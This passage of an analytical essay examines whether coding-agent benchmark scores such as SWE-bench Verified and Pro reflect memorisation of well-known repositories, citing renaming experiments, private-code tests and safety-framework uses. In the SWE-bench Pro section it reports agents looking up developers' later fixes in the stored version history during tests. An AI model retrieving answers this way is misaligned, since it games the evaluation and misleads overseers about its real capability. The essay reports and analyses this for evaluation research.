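Given this overlap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resolve rate should have fallen for issues opened after the cutoff if it had benefited from seeing the fixes. Zhang and colleagues found that the rate was fairly stable from quarter to quarter, with a slight dip at the end of 2024 and a recovery in early 2025. One weakness of this check is that training data usually contains few copies of anything written in the months just before the cutoff. The result still makes it unlikely that bugs got steadily harder over this period, but it cannot explain why Verified's much older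 issues are so much easier.

*PROBE* (2026), a study that compares the bugs coding agents find with those that maintainers fixed, contains a more formal version of this check. Within each repository, the researchers ranked the fixed bugs by date, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. They then compared the ranks of the bugs that an agent had found with the ranks to be expected if dates made no difference. Their statistic is

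*D* = max |*F*<sub>found</sub>(*r*) − *F*<sub>0</sub>(*r*)|,

where *F*<sub>found</sub>(*r*) is the share of the found bugs with a rank of at most *r*, and *F*<sub>0</sub>(*r*) is the expected share. To see how large *D* would be by chance, they reshuffled the found and missed bugs within each repository 100,000 times. After correction for the number of agent runs tested, the smallest p-value was 0.204, so they found no sign that agents favoured earlier or later fixes.

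Because every comparison stays within one repository, differences between projects can't distort the result. But the test works only for a model whose training cutoff falls between the first and last fixes. A model trained on all of the fixes, or none, would show no gap between early and late bugs. The test also can't detect repository-level memorisation, since familiarity with a project would help with its early and late bugs alike.

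A repository created after a model's training cutoff may still contain code the model was trained on. Wu and colleagues tested for signs of training on 580 RepoBench projects, all created between October and December 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models they studied. The test flagged between 68 and 82 projects, depending on the model. If the test is well calibrated, it would flag about 29 by chance at the threshold they used, so the excess is between 7% and 9% of the projects. They attribute the signs of memorisation to new projects reusing older code, structure and documentation. If the same applies to new issues in mature projects, a model may recognise most of the code around a bug that was first reported after its cutoff.

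Rules for selecting new tasks can also create differences that seem to be caused by date. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) pairs tasks from a standard repair benchmark with recent issues from other popular projects. It includes only recent issues whose fix resolved no other issue and was made in a single commit (one recorded change to the code). This rule makes it clear which files belong to the fix, but it probably also favours small, tidy changes. A model could then do better on the recent tasks despite having seen less of them, which would hide any benefit from memory on the older tasks.

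SWE-bench-Live's comparison lacks old issues from repositories outside SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues designed its collection procedure to install the software versions available at the time of each issue, so it could also gather tasks from before 2023. Testing a model with a known cutoff on old issues from projects such as Conan and Keras, with fixes about the size of those in Verified, would show whether it does better on old code everywhere or only in the repositories that SWE-bench uses.

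## What happens when familiar names and layouts are removed

Comparisons between repositories always leave some doubt about whether the tasks are equally hard. Researchers can avoid this doubt by keeping the task and changing only the repository's names and layout. If a model fixes a Django bug less often after researchers rename Django's files and classes, the difficulty of the original bug can't explain the drop.

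The main experiment of this kind is in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Its recall test had found signs of leakage in most Verified tasks. In more than 18% of the tasks, each model could recall part of the patch or details of the tests. To find out whether such memories help once a model can read the code, the researchers disguised the repositories and let agents work on the same bugs.

### Four kinds of disguise

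The SchrodingerRepo tool can change a task in four ways. The mildest is to reword the issue. One language model rewrites the text, another checks that no requirement is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.

To rename a project's code, the tool collects the names of the project's own files, classes, functions and module-level variables, leaving out any that belong to Python or to other libraries. It splits each name into words and gives each word the same replacement wherever it appears. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would then become `Ledger` in other names. Class names keep their capitals and function names keep their underscores.

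The files on disk stay as they were. A translator converts everything the agent reads, including the issue and any error messages, into the new names. When the agent runs a command or edits a file, the translator changes the names back to the originals. To limit mistakes, it reverses only substitutions that have already appeared in that run.

The tool can also shuffle the functions and classes in a file, and the methods in a class. Some definitions must come before others, such as a class that another class extends, so the tool works out these constraints and picks a random order that satisfies them. Finally, a coding agent can rewrite the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same and still contains the bug.

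The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on every reordered or rewritten version and kept it only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. To save computation, they reordered only the files that the reference patch changes and rewrote only the code it affects. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each of the four changes and judged that the agent still had equivalent information for resolving the issue.

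### How much the agents lost

All the models used mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that runs commands in a terminal, with a limit of 250 actions per task. The researchers made three versions of each disguise with different random choices and averaged the results. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Nearby code rewritten | All four |
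|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

Together, the four changes lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue by at most 2.0. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four changes combined.

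Gemini lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. We would expect a large loss on those tasks if memorisation had been raising its score. Without Gemini's results on the other 200 tasks, though, we can't tell whether it lost more on the tasks it was more likely to have memorised.

With all four changes, the agents also took about twice as many actions. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 46 to 100. Exploration (moving between folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments) made up 82% to 84% of the additional actions. Ordinary runs may also be mostly exploration, so this share alone doesn't show that the changes hurt searching more than editing.

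Some tasks may have been lost because the agent reached the limit of 250 actions before it found the bug. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 100 actions, so some of its runs could have been that long. A higher limit might have recovered part of the loss.

The bug django-11999 is an example of how the agent can use the extra actions. A programmer defines a method `get_FOO_display()`, where FOO is a field's name, and Django overwrites it with its own version. With the original names, the agent searched `django/db/models/` for `get_.*_display` and found the code in `fields/__init__.py`. The fix is to check whether the method already exists before adding one.

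In the disguised version, this code was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent listed directories and searched both source and test files before it opened the right one. It then read more code, tests and configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch, but after 217 actions instead of 37. Some of the extra work therefore went into confirming the location after the agent had found it.

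### Rewording an issue and removing information from it

The small effect of rewording suggests that models can use what they remember without seeing an issue's exact text. Rewriting an issue can lower scores much more if it also removes information. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang used patterns from real conversations to rewrite benchmark issues the way developers phrase requests to a coding assistant. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out in *RealSWE* (2026) that these rewrites change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes affect the score.

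Kim and colleagues compared 718 real requests with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. They found that 88% of the real requests described the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. They then rewrote 381 tasks to match the real requests. The resolve rates of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and by roughly 5 to 12 points on bug fixes.

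In tests that varied one feature of the issue at a time, stating the desired behaviour raised the resolve rate on bug fixes by about 8 points. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's software made no measurable difference, and a casual tone had a small effect that varied by model. Memorisation is not needed to explain these results, because a programmer would also do worse without knowing what the code should do. A drop after rewriting an issue is evidence of memorisation only if the new version contains the same information, as SchrodingerRepo's reworded issues are supposed to.

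### Memory and the meaning of names

The same objection applies to renaming. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* attributes the losses to agents' reliance on familiar features of the repository, since the task, the code's behaviour and the tests all stay the same. That explanation assumes the new names would help a newcomer as much as the old ones, which often seems doubtful. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that `QuerySet` relates to database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Some replacements in the django-11999 example are close in meaning, such as `storage_engine` for `db`, but others are poorer, such as `anchor.py` for `base.py`.

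Misleading names can hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested this on short pieces of code with models from 2024. They replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` in one version, and with names from an unrelated piece of code in another. The table shows how often each model completed a function correctly.

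| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered scores by at most about 4 points, and one model scored slightly higher. Misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. The exercises came from HumanEval, a well-known public benchmark that was probably in the models' training data. If the models had needed the original names to recall the answers, placeholders should have lowered scores more, although the rest of the supplied code might have been enough for the models to recall them.

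When Shen and colleagues asked the models to summarise the code, the summaries also shifted towards what the misleading borrowed names suggested. In a separate test, the models had to identify a variable's type from code that was enough to determine it, and changing the variable's name made little difference. Names therefore seem to matter most when a model has to guess what code is for, as an agent does when it decides which of several hundred files to open.

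*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside programming. The researchers replaced the terms in a game's formal rules and had models apply those rules over several moves. Ordinary dictionary words, which SchrodingerRepo also uses as replacements, caused the most trouble, and random strings of characters caused the least.

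In *When Names Disappear* (2025), however, renaming made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though names don't affect it. The paper suggests that familiar names may sometimes act as "access keys" to memorised answers. In Django, the name `QuerySet` may both trigger recall of code the model has seen and describe what the class does.

Using placeholders in SchrodingerRepo would remove the useful meanings along with the misleading ones, so it would not isolate memory either. Renaming also may not remove all of a model's memory. A model might recognise Django from its structure or external libraries, and the loss would then understate how much the model relies on what it knows. Renaming disrupts memory of individual fixes as well as of the repository, so the loss on Verified could reflect either or both.

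### Drops caused by harder searching

Agents can lose as much when researchers deliberately make the code harder to trace. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, made three changes to the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does:

- They routed imports through a chain of four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing and placed near-copies of it nearby.
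- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. Li and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at combining information from several files. A human newcomer would also struggle to tell a file from its near-copies, so the drop is weak evidence about memorisation. When an agent has to search more after a change, it may be because it can no longer use what it remembered or because the task has become harder.

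Before the changes, GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it resolved. Memorised file locations would produce this pattern, but so would a good search for a term from the issue.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, made smaller changes. They swapped the branches of conditions, rewrote loops, inserted unused code and renamed local variables, but kept the names of files, functions and classes. They tested four models and two agent programs on 28 tasks from Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted every task 20 times with the original code and 20 times with altered code, so random variation between runs is much less of a problem than in most such experiments.

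The resolve rate fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. With mini-swe-agent, which SchrodingerRepo also uses, the average loss on Verified was 1.25 points. This is in line with the small effects of reordering and rewriting in SchrodingerRepo and suggests that agents don't depend heavily on the exact form of the code.

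These losses were larger on Pro than on Verified with both agent programs. If they came from memory, they should have been larger on Verified, because OpenAI found weaker signs of exposure for Pro. The 54 tasks are a small sample, and Pro's tasks are harder to begin with. But some of the losses had an obvious cause other than memory. The researchers had planted unused methods and strings containing words from the issue, and in one case these misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for such a word.

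### The control on fresh tasks

To separate memory from the quality of the names, researchers can make the same changes to repositories or tasks that the model doesn't know. Poor names should hurt there too, whereas there would be no memory to lose. The estimate is

memory effect ≈ (*F*<sub>original</sub> − *F*<sub>disguised</sub>) − (*U*<sub>original</sub> − *U*<sub>disguised</sub>),

where *F* is the resolve rate on familiar tasks and *U* the rate on unfamiliar ones.

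*Schrödinger's Code Repository* includes a control of this kind, with 110 tasks from the March 2026 batch of SWE-rebench, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them with the original repositories and 17.27% with all four changes, which is 19 tasks each time. Its loss on Verified was 11.2 points, so the formula gives

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) ≈ 11.2 points.

Taken at face value, memory accounts for the entire loss. The researchers conclude that their changes do not make tasks harder to solve.

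The control is too small to support this. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of 46.8 points, or about 24% of its successes. If poor names had the same proportional effect on the fresh tasks, the model would lose four or five of its 19 successes, or about 4 percentage points. For two independent samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. The real margin is smaller because both scores come from the same 110 tasks, but it would have to be less than half of that 10 points to rule out a 4-point loss.

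The tasks that a model solves in a hard set may also be the ones where names matter least. If most of the 19 tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved were bugs whose issues clearly identified the right code, it could have solved them under almost any names. Verified has many more tasks that the model can solve, including some that it might only just solve.

The number of actions is better evidence for the memory view, because all 110 tasks contribute to it. With the repositories disguised, GPT-5.4-mini took 8% more actions on the fresh tasks and 76% more on Verified. If new names made every project harder to explore, the increase on fresh tasks should have been larger. The paper also reports a larger increase in long-standing, widely used repositories, as expected if memory were involved, but gives no separate figures for them.

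This comparison has weaknesses. The fresh tasks come from different projects, whose original names may have been less helpful to begin with. The model also failed on more than four-fifths of the fresh tasks, and an agent that is already lost, or that settles early on a wrong answer, may not search for longer when the names change. Comparing only the tasks it solved both times would be fairer, but there are at most 19 of them.

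The researchers also tried the disguises on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench: Conan, Reflex and Streamlink. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 66.40. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost less than half a point but took 41% more actions. Special familiarity with SWE-bench's twelve repositories cannot explain these effects. Either the models had also learned these three projects, or the new names made the code harder to understand. Asking similar questions about Django or SymPy, which are in SWE-bench, would show whether renaming hurts performance more on those repositories.

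### The same changes to older and newer bugs

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) made a more balanced comparison in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They made the same kinds of changes to two sets of Java bugs, replacing names with synonyms and rewriting loops and conditions. The sets were Defects4J, a long-established collection of bugs from mature projects, and GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023. The models received the faulty function and a failing test, so they didn't have to search a repository.

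All seven models scored 4 to 16 points lower on the altered Defects4J bugs. The researchers tested three of the models on both sets. The table shows the change in the average share of prompts that produced a working patch, counting only bugs that the model had fixed at least once in their original form.

| Model | Defects4J bugs | Change (points) | GitBug-Java bugs | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
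| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | −4.9 | 37 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | −4.0 | 17 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | −5.8 | 15 | −8.7 |

All three drops on Defects4J are statistically significant, and none of the changes on GitBug-Java is. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but GitBug-Java, the newer set, has so few bugs that the test could easily miss a loss of 4 or 5 points. Those bugs could also have been in the training data, because the paper puts the models' training cutoffs in October and November 2023, at or after the end of the period that GitBug-Java covers.

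Counting only bugs that a model had fixed at least once also exaggerates the losses somewhat. Each model had ten attempts per bug, and some of the single successes would have been lucky, so a second round of ten attempts would often fail to repeat them even on unchanged code. This matters most for weak models. StarCoder2 averaged 13.9% on its 36 bugs, close to the 10% minimum for inclusion, so part of its fall to 6.1% probably wasn't caused by the changes. The effect should be much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 77%.

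The researchers also measured how familiar the original code was to four open models. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, which for each token *x<sub>i</sub>* is

NLL = −log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token after reading the ones before it. A low average means that the model finds the code easy to predict. All four models lost most on the fifth of the bugs whose code they found most predictable. In the more predictable half, loss and familiarity were modestly correlated, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.40.

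Code can also be predictable because it is conventional. A model may fix bugs in such code more often, so its fix rate can fall further. For three of the four models, the fix rate fell more on the least predictable code than on moderately predictable code, which memorisation would not explain.

Replacing names with synonyms rarely hurt the models by itself, except for Google's Gemma 2. Nesting one condition inside another hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o the most. In SchrodingerRepo, however, renaming did the most harm. This may be because a synonym keeps the meaning of a name, while a replacement such as `LedgerSuite` does not. Or names may matter mainly for finding the right code, which De Koning and colleagues had already done for their models. Giving SchrodingerRepo a dictionary of close synonyms would help decide between these explanations, because the new names would differ from the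 ones a model remembers but would still guide its search.

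## Whether knowing a repository should count towards coding ability

Even if researchers could measure exactly how many points a model gains from knowing Django, they would still have to decide whether to subtract them. Liang and colleagues accept that such knowledge is useful in ordinary work. The disagreement is about what people use the score for.

### A record of work or a forecast

People who would count knowledge of a repository treat a score as a record of useful work. A model that fixes a bug in Django has helped Django's users, however it found the right file, and human maintainers also rely on what they remember. Brand and Denain note that the time estimates in SWE-bench Verified are for an experienced engineer who already knows the codebase. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had engineers fix four bugs that were estimated to take under 15 minutes each, and the fixes took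 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Unfamiliar code may explain some of the extra time, although four bugs are very few and it is unclear how well these engineers knew the projects.

Others treat the score as a forecast, for example of how often an agent will fix a company's own bugs. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on closed code that models will not know. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of capability. The benchmark must match the intended work, the solution must not come from earlier exposure or from something the agent finds during the test, and the tests must reject wrong code. Repository-level memory can violate the first condition even when the other two hold. A model that has never seen a particular Django bug or its fix may still do better on it than on an equally hard bug in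 a bank's payment system.

But private code usually has some familiar parts. If the bank built its website with Django, a model that knows how to use Django's `QuerySet` has an advantage there too. Knowing which file defines `QuerySet` helps much less, because the bank's engineers rarely edit Django itself. SWE-bench tests the work of Django's maintainers, and both kinds of knowledge help with that work.

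This matters when choosing a model. Suppose model A resolves 80% of tasks in familiar repositories and 50% in unfamiliar ones, while model B resolves 74% and 60%.

| Share of tasks from familiar repositories | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

If *f* is the share of familiar tasks, A scores 50 + 30*f* and B scores 60 + 14*f*. The scores are equal when *f* is 62.5%. A leads by 6 points on a benchmark of well-known projects, but B would score 10 points higher for a company with only private code. Subtracting a fixed amount from every public score would not correct the ranking, because A loses 30 points on unfamiliar code and B loses only 14.

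Rankings can also reverse between two public projects. In *ISO-Bench* (2026), agents tried to speed up code in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The best agent on one project was among the worst on the other. The paper attributes this to the approaches the agents tended to choose. Claude Code usually took a different approach from the developers, and this worked on vLLM but failed on SGLang. The other agents took the developers' approach more often and had the opposite results. A reversal between public and private code therefore does not by itself show that memory caused it.

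### The three sets of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro includes private code, so it comes closer to testing the forecast. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, which their company, Scale AI, divided into three sets:

| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 open-source projects | 731 | Anyone can download the tasks |
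| Held-out | 12 other open-source projects | 858 | Scale keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 18 private codebases from startups | 276 | Scale keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

All the open-source projects have share-alike (copyleft) licences, such as the GPL. Like SWE Atlas, Deng and colleagues expect these licences to deter AI companies from training on the code. But the code is still online, and Anthropic's screen found signs of memorised solutions in Pro as well as in Verified.

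The held-out set could separate two effects because its code is public, like the public set's, but its tasks are unpublished. A drop from the public set to the held-out set would suggest that companies had tuned their models to the published tasks or projects. A further drop on the commercial set would suggest that models benefit from having seen public code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale is keeping the held-out set for future analysis and internal use. The available comparison, between the public and commercial sets, combines both effects.

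In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, has a page of more recent commercial scores, which it copied from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. The four models below used the same agent program, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. The margins are Scale's 95% intervals.

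| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 resemble the invented models A and B. GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points ahead on the public set and 3.7 points behind on the commercial set. The margin of error on the commercial difference is about 8.6 points, so the two models may be equally good on private code. The 10.9-point swing between the sets is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, but it is the largest among the six possible pairs of models, which makes it more likely to be partly luck.

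All four models scored lower on the commercial set. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases, while Scale Labs emphasises that the models had not seen the code before. The published descriptions do not compare the two sets by programming language or size of fix, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

The choice of projects could also produce a drop of this size. On the public set, every model resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models exceeded 50% in others. Suppose resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points. Random groups of 11 and 18 repositories would then differ by chance, with a 95% margin of

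1.96 × 15 × √(1/11 + 1/18) ≈ 11 points.

The average drop in the table is 10.2 points. Because all four models faced the same repositories, their four drops are not independent evidence.

Older entries on the two leaderboards show much larger drops, partly because the conditions differ. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial one, a drop of 33.6 points, but the public score comes from a later run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. With 50 turns and a $2 limit, it resolved 17.6% of the public tasks, which reduces the drop to 8.5 points.

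### What the fall from 80% to 23% meant

When Pro appeared, the best models resolved about 23% of its public tasks and more than 70% of Verified's. A few months later, the best Verified score was about 80%. Many readers took the difference between the benchmarks as a measure of contamination, and Morph still calls the gap between a model's two scores "the cleanest measure of how much Verified overstates capability". The reasoning is that models could recall code from Verified's repositories but not from Pro's, so the extra points on Verified must have come from memory.

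This does not follow, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. Pro excludes trivial edits of up to ten lines, and its average fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. It also includes tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

The early limits on turns and cost lowered Pro scores as well. Without them, Sonnet 4 gained 25 points on the public set and GPT-5 gained 16. Task wording had a similarly large effect. Deng and colleagues had people add detailed requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, although its knowledge of the repositories had not changed.

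In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If unfamiliar code kept scores at 23%, models must have since become familiar with it or learned to manage without knowing it. The rise could be due to better models or to training on the published tasks. More generous limits and better agent programs also contributed. The highest score on Scale's own leaderboard is 61.5%, so the 80.3% presumably comes from a company testing its model with its own agent program. Such programs can make a large difference. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% in OpenAI's set-up and 41.0% in Scale's.

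Some agents also found the answers during the test. The benchmark's software environments included each project's full version history, where an agent could look up the developers' later fix. Morph cites a user's report that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 21 of 100 tasks.

The commercial set helps to judge how much of the rise came from training on the public tasks, because companies could not download the commercial ones. In Scale's tests, the best commercial score rose 33.7 points between 2025 and 2026, from 17.8% to 51.5%, while the best public score rose 35.6 points, from 25.9% to 61.5%. Since the two gains were almost equal, better models, agent programs and limits could account for nearly all of the public gain on Scale's leaderboard. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 80.3%, which has no matching commercial score.

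### The audit of Pro's tasks

OpenAI's July article was mainly about faulty tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were classed as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro, five months after dropping Verified.

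As in Verified, some tests require details that are missing from the task description. Some task descriptions contradict the tests, and other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions for a task from the Open Library project specify a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

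The audit also gives a reason to doubt the highest scores. If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 14.4 points from broken ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 5 points, or about 37 tasks, must have come from tasks with a different main fault. The lower counts from the agents' review reduce this minimum to 3.6 points, or about 26 tasks. The model may have passed these tasks by guessing the project's conventions or remembering its code, as with the faulty tasks in Verified. On Pro, it could also have found the fix in the stored history.

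Scale released a revised public set of 642 tasks in September 2026, and agents now work on it offline. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro in its index of coding agents in June, because some models had copied fixes from the stored history. The Decoder reports that the replacement changed the ranking. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. On Pro alone, Codex had scored 31. A buyer choosing between the two agents could have decided differently because of a single benchmark in the index.

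### Telling models to ignore what they know

Another way to imitate unfamiliar code is to tell a model not to use its own knowledge. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two models from 2024. The 482 test questions were about open-source Java projects and came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the answers the original askers had accepted.

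In one experiment, Claude could search a project's files and a map of how its classes and functions connect. Its score averaged 6.95 when it could also use its own knowledge and 6.11 when it was told to ignore that knowledge. The researchers conclude that much of the models' success comes from remembering Stack Overflow answers, some of which the models reproduced almost word for word.

The drop of 0.84 may partly come from a change of judge. The figure of 6.95 is exactly the average of two judges' scores, 6.45 from Claude and 7.45 from GPT-4o. But the paper's description of its methods implies that only one judge graded the answers in this experiment. If that judge was Claude, the like-for-like drop is 0.34.

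The instruction also poorly reproduces the conditions of working on private code. In a private repository, a model would lack knowledge of that project's code but keep everything else it knows. A model cannot forget on request, and trying to comply may make it stop using general knowledge of Java that it would apply in any project.

Comparing questions by date provides better evidence. Without access to the code, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, and GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. The gap remained with code search, where the averages were 7.00 and 5.68. But the newer questions may be harder. Alebachew and colleagues note that developers now take many questions to chatbots instead of Stack Overflow, so those still posted there may be the ones chatbots answer badly.

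Even if memory explains the whole gap, it is probably memory of particular answers more than of the projects' code. Scores were only weakly correlated with a project's stars and forks (below 0.22 in absolute value). But all the projects were fairly popular, and a wider range might have shown a stronger relationship. People who think a model's knowledge should count towards coding ability can also point out that Claude's answers were better when it used that knowledge, and a programmer asking the question would want the better answer.

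### Results from inside companies

Two large companies published tests on their own code in 2026. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Harvest from requests that Meta's engineers had typed into a coding assistant. The code is in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects, and most of the tasks are in Hack, a language developed at Meta. Five leading models each resolved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 58.2%, but it had scored 80.8% on Verified.

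The median change in Harvest is about as large as in SWE-bench, so bigger fixes probably don't explain the lower scores. Each request in Harvest had also led to an accepted change that the assistant helped to write, which should favour tasks that AI can do. Unfamiliar code is a plausible reason for the lower scores, but Hack is also much rarer than Python in public code, and engineers' requests are less precise than GitHub issues. Less precise requests lowered resolve rates in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. With 132 tasks, the best score also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

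In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 product requests from Alibaba. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed six, or 14.0%. This is far below any recent score on SWE-bench Verified, but the median change in these tasks was 1,465 lines in 15 files, about a hundred times as many lines as in SWE-bench.

The Alibaba results do suggest that knowledge of the business matters on private code. Within this set of tasks, the number of changed lines had almost no relation to a model's score. Scores depended more on the share of requirements the agent had to infer from the purpose of the request. Eight models averaged 75.0 points out of 100 where less than a quarter of the requirements had to be inferred, and 56.8 where more than half did. An experienced employee might fill such gaps from knowledge of the business, which is rarely in public training data.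 Tests on Django give little indication of how well a model copes without this knowledge.

Neither company ran the same kind of task on a well-known public repository, so neither result shows how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. A company choosing a model can still learn more from a test like theirs than from a public ranking, because the tasks resemble its own work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) recommends checking the size of a benchmark's fixes and the hints in its tasks before interpreting resolve rates.

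### Coding scores in release and safety decisions

OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering was an important part of the framework. In its July audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it gave no example of a faulty coding score changing a decision. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also tracks SWE-Bench Pro on a public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives informing safety discussions as one reason for doing so.

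Whether familiarity with a repository should count depends on the risk being assessed. If the concern is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, its knowledge of Django should count, because Django runs many public websites and excluding that knowledge from the score would understate the risk. A model that automated research inside an AI company would work mostly on private code, so its score on Django would overstate that risk unless the company had also trained the model on that code.

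A public ranking could mislead a safety team. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can resolve 55% of the tasks in its private research code. Of the invented models A and B, only B, at 60%, would need them, but A would look more capable on a benchmark of well-known projects.

Underestimating a model can be just as serious as overestimating it. With tight limits on turns and cost, Sonnet 4 appeared to resolve 17.6% of Pro's public tasks, less than half of what it resolved with more turns and a larger budget. A safety team that relied on the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

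OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. New tasks would prevent models from recalling an existing fix. But if developers set those tasks in Django, a model that knows Django would still have an advantage.

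## How to control for popularity and familiarity

Researchers who want to compare equally well-known repositories usually start with stars, forks and downloads, because these counts are free to collect. But the counts don't show how familiarity with a repository differs between models. An evaluator therefore has to probe each model's knowledge of a repository before giving it any tasks.

### Popularity counts and direct probes

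| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
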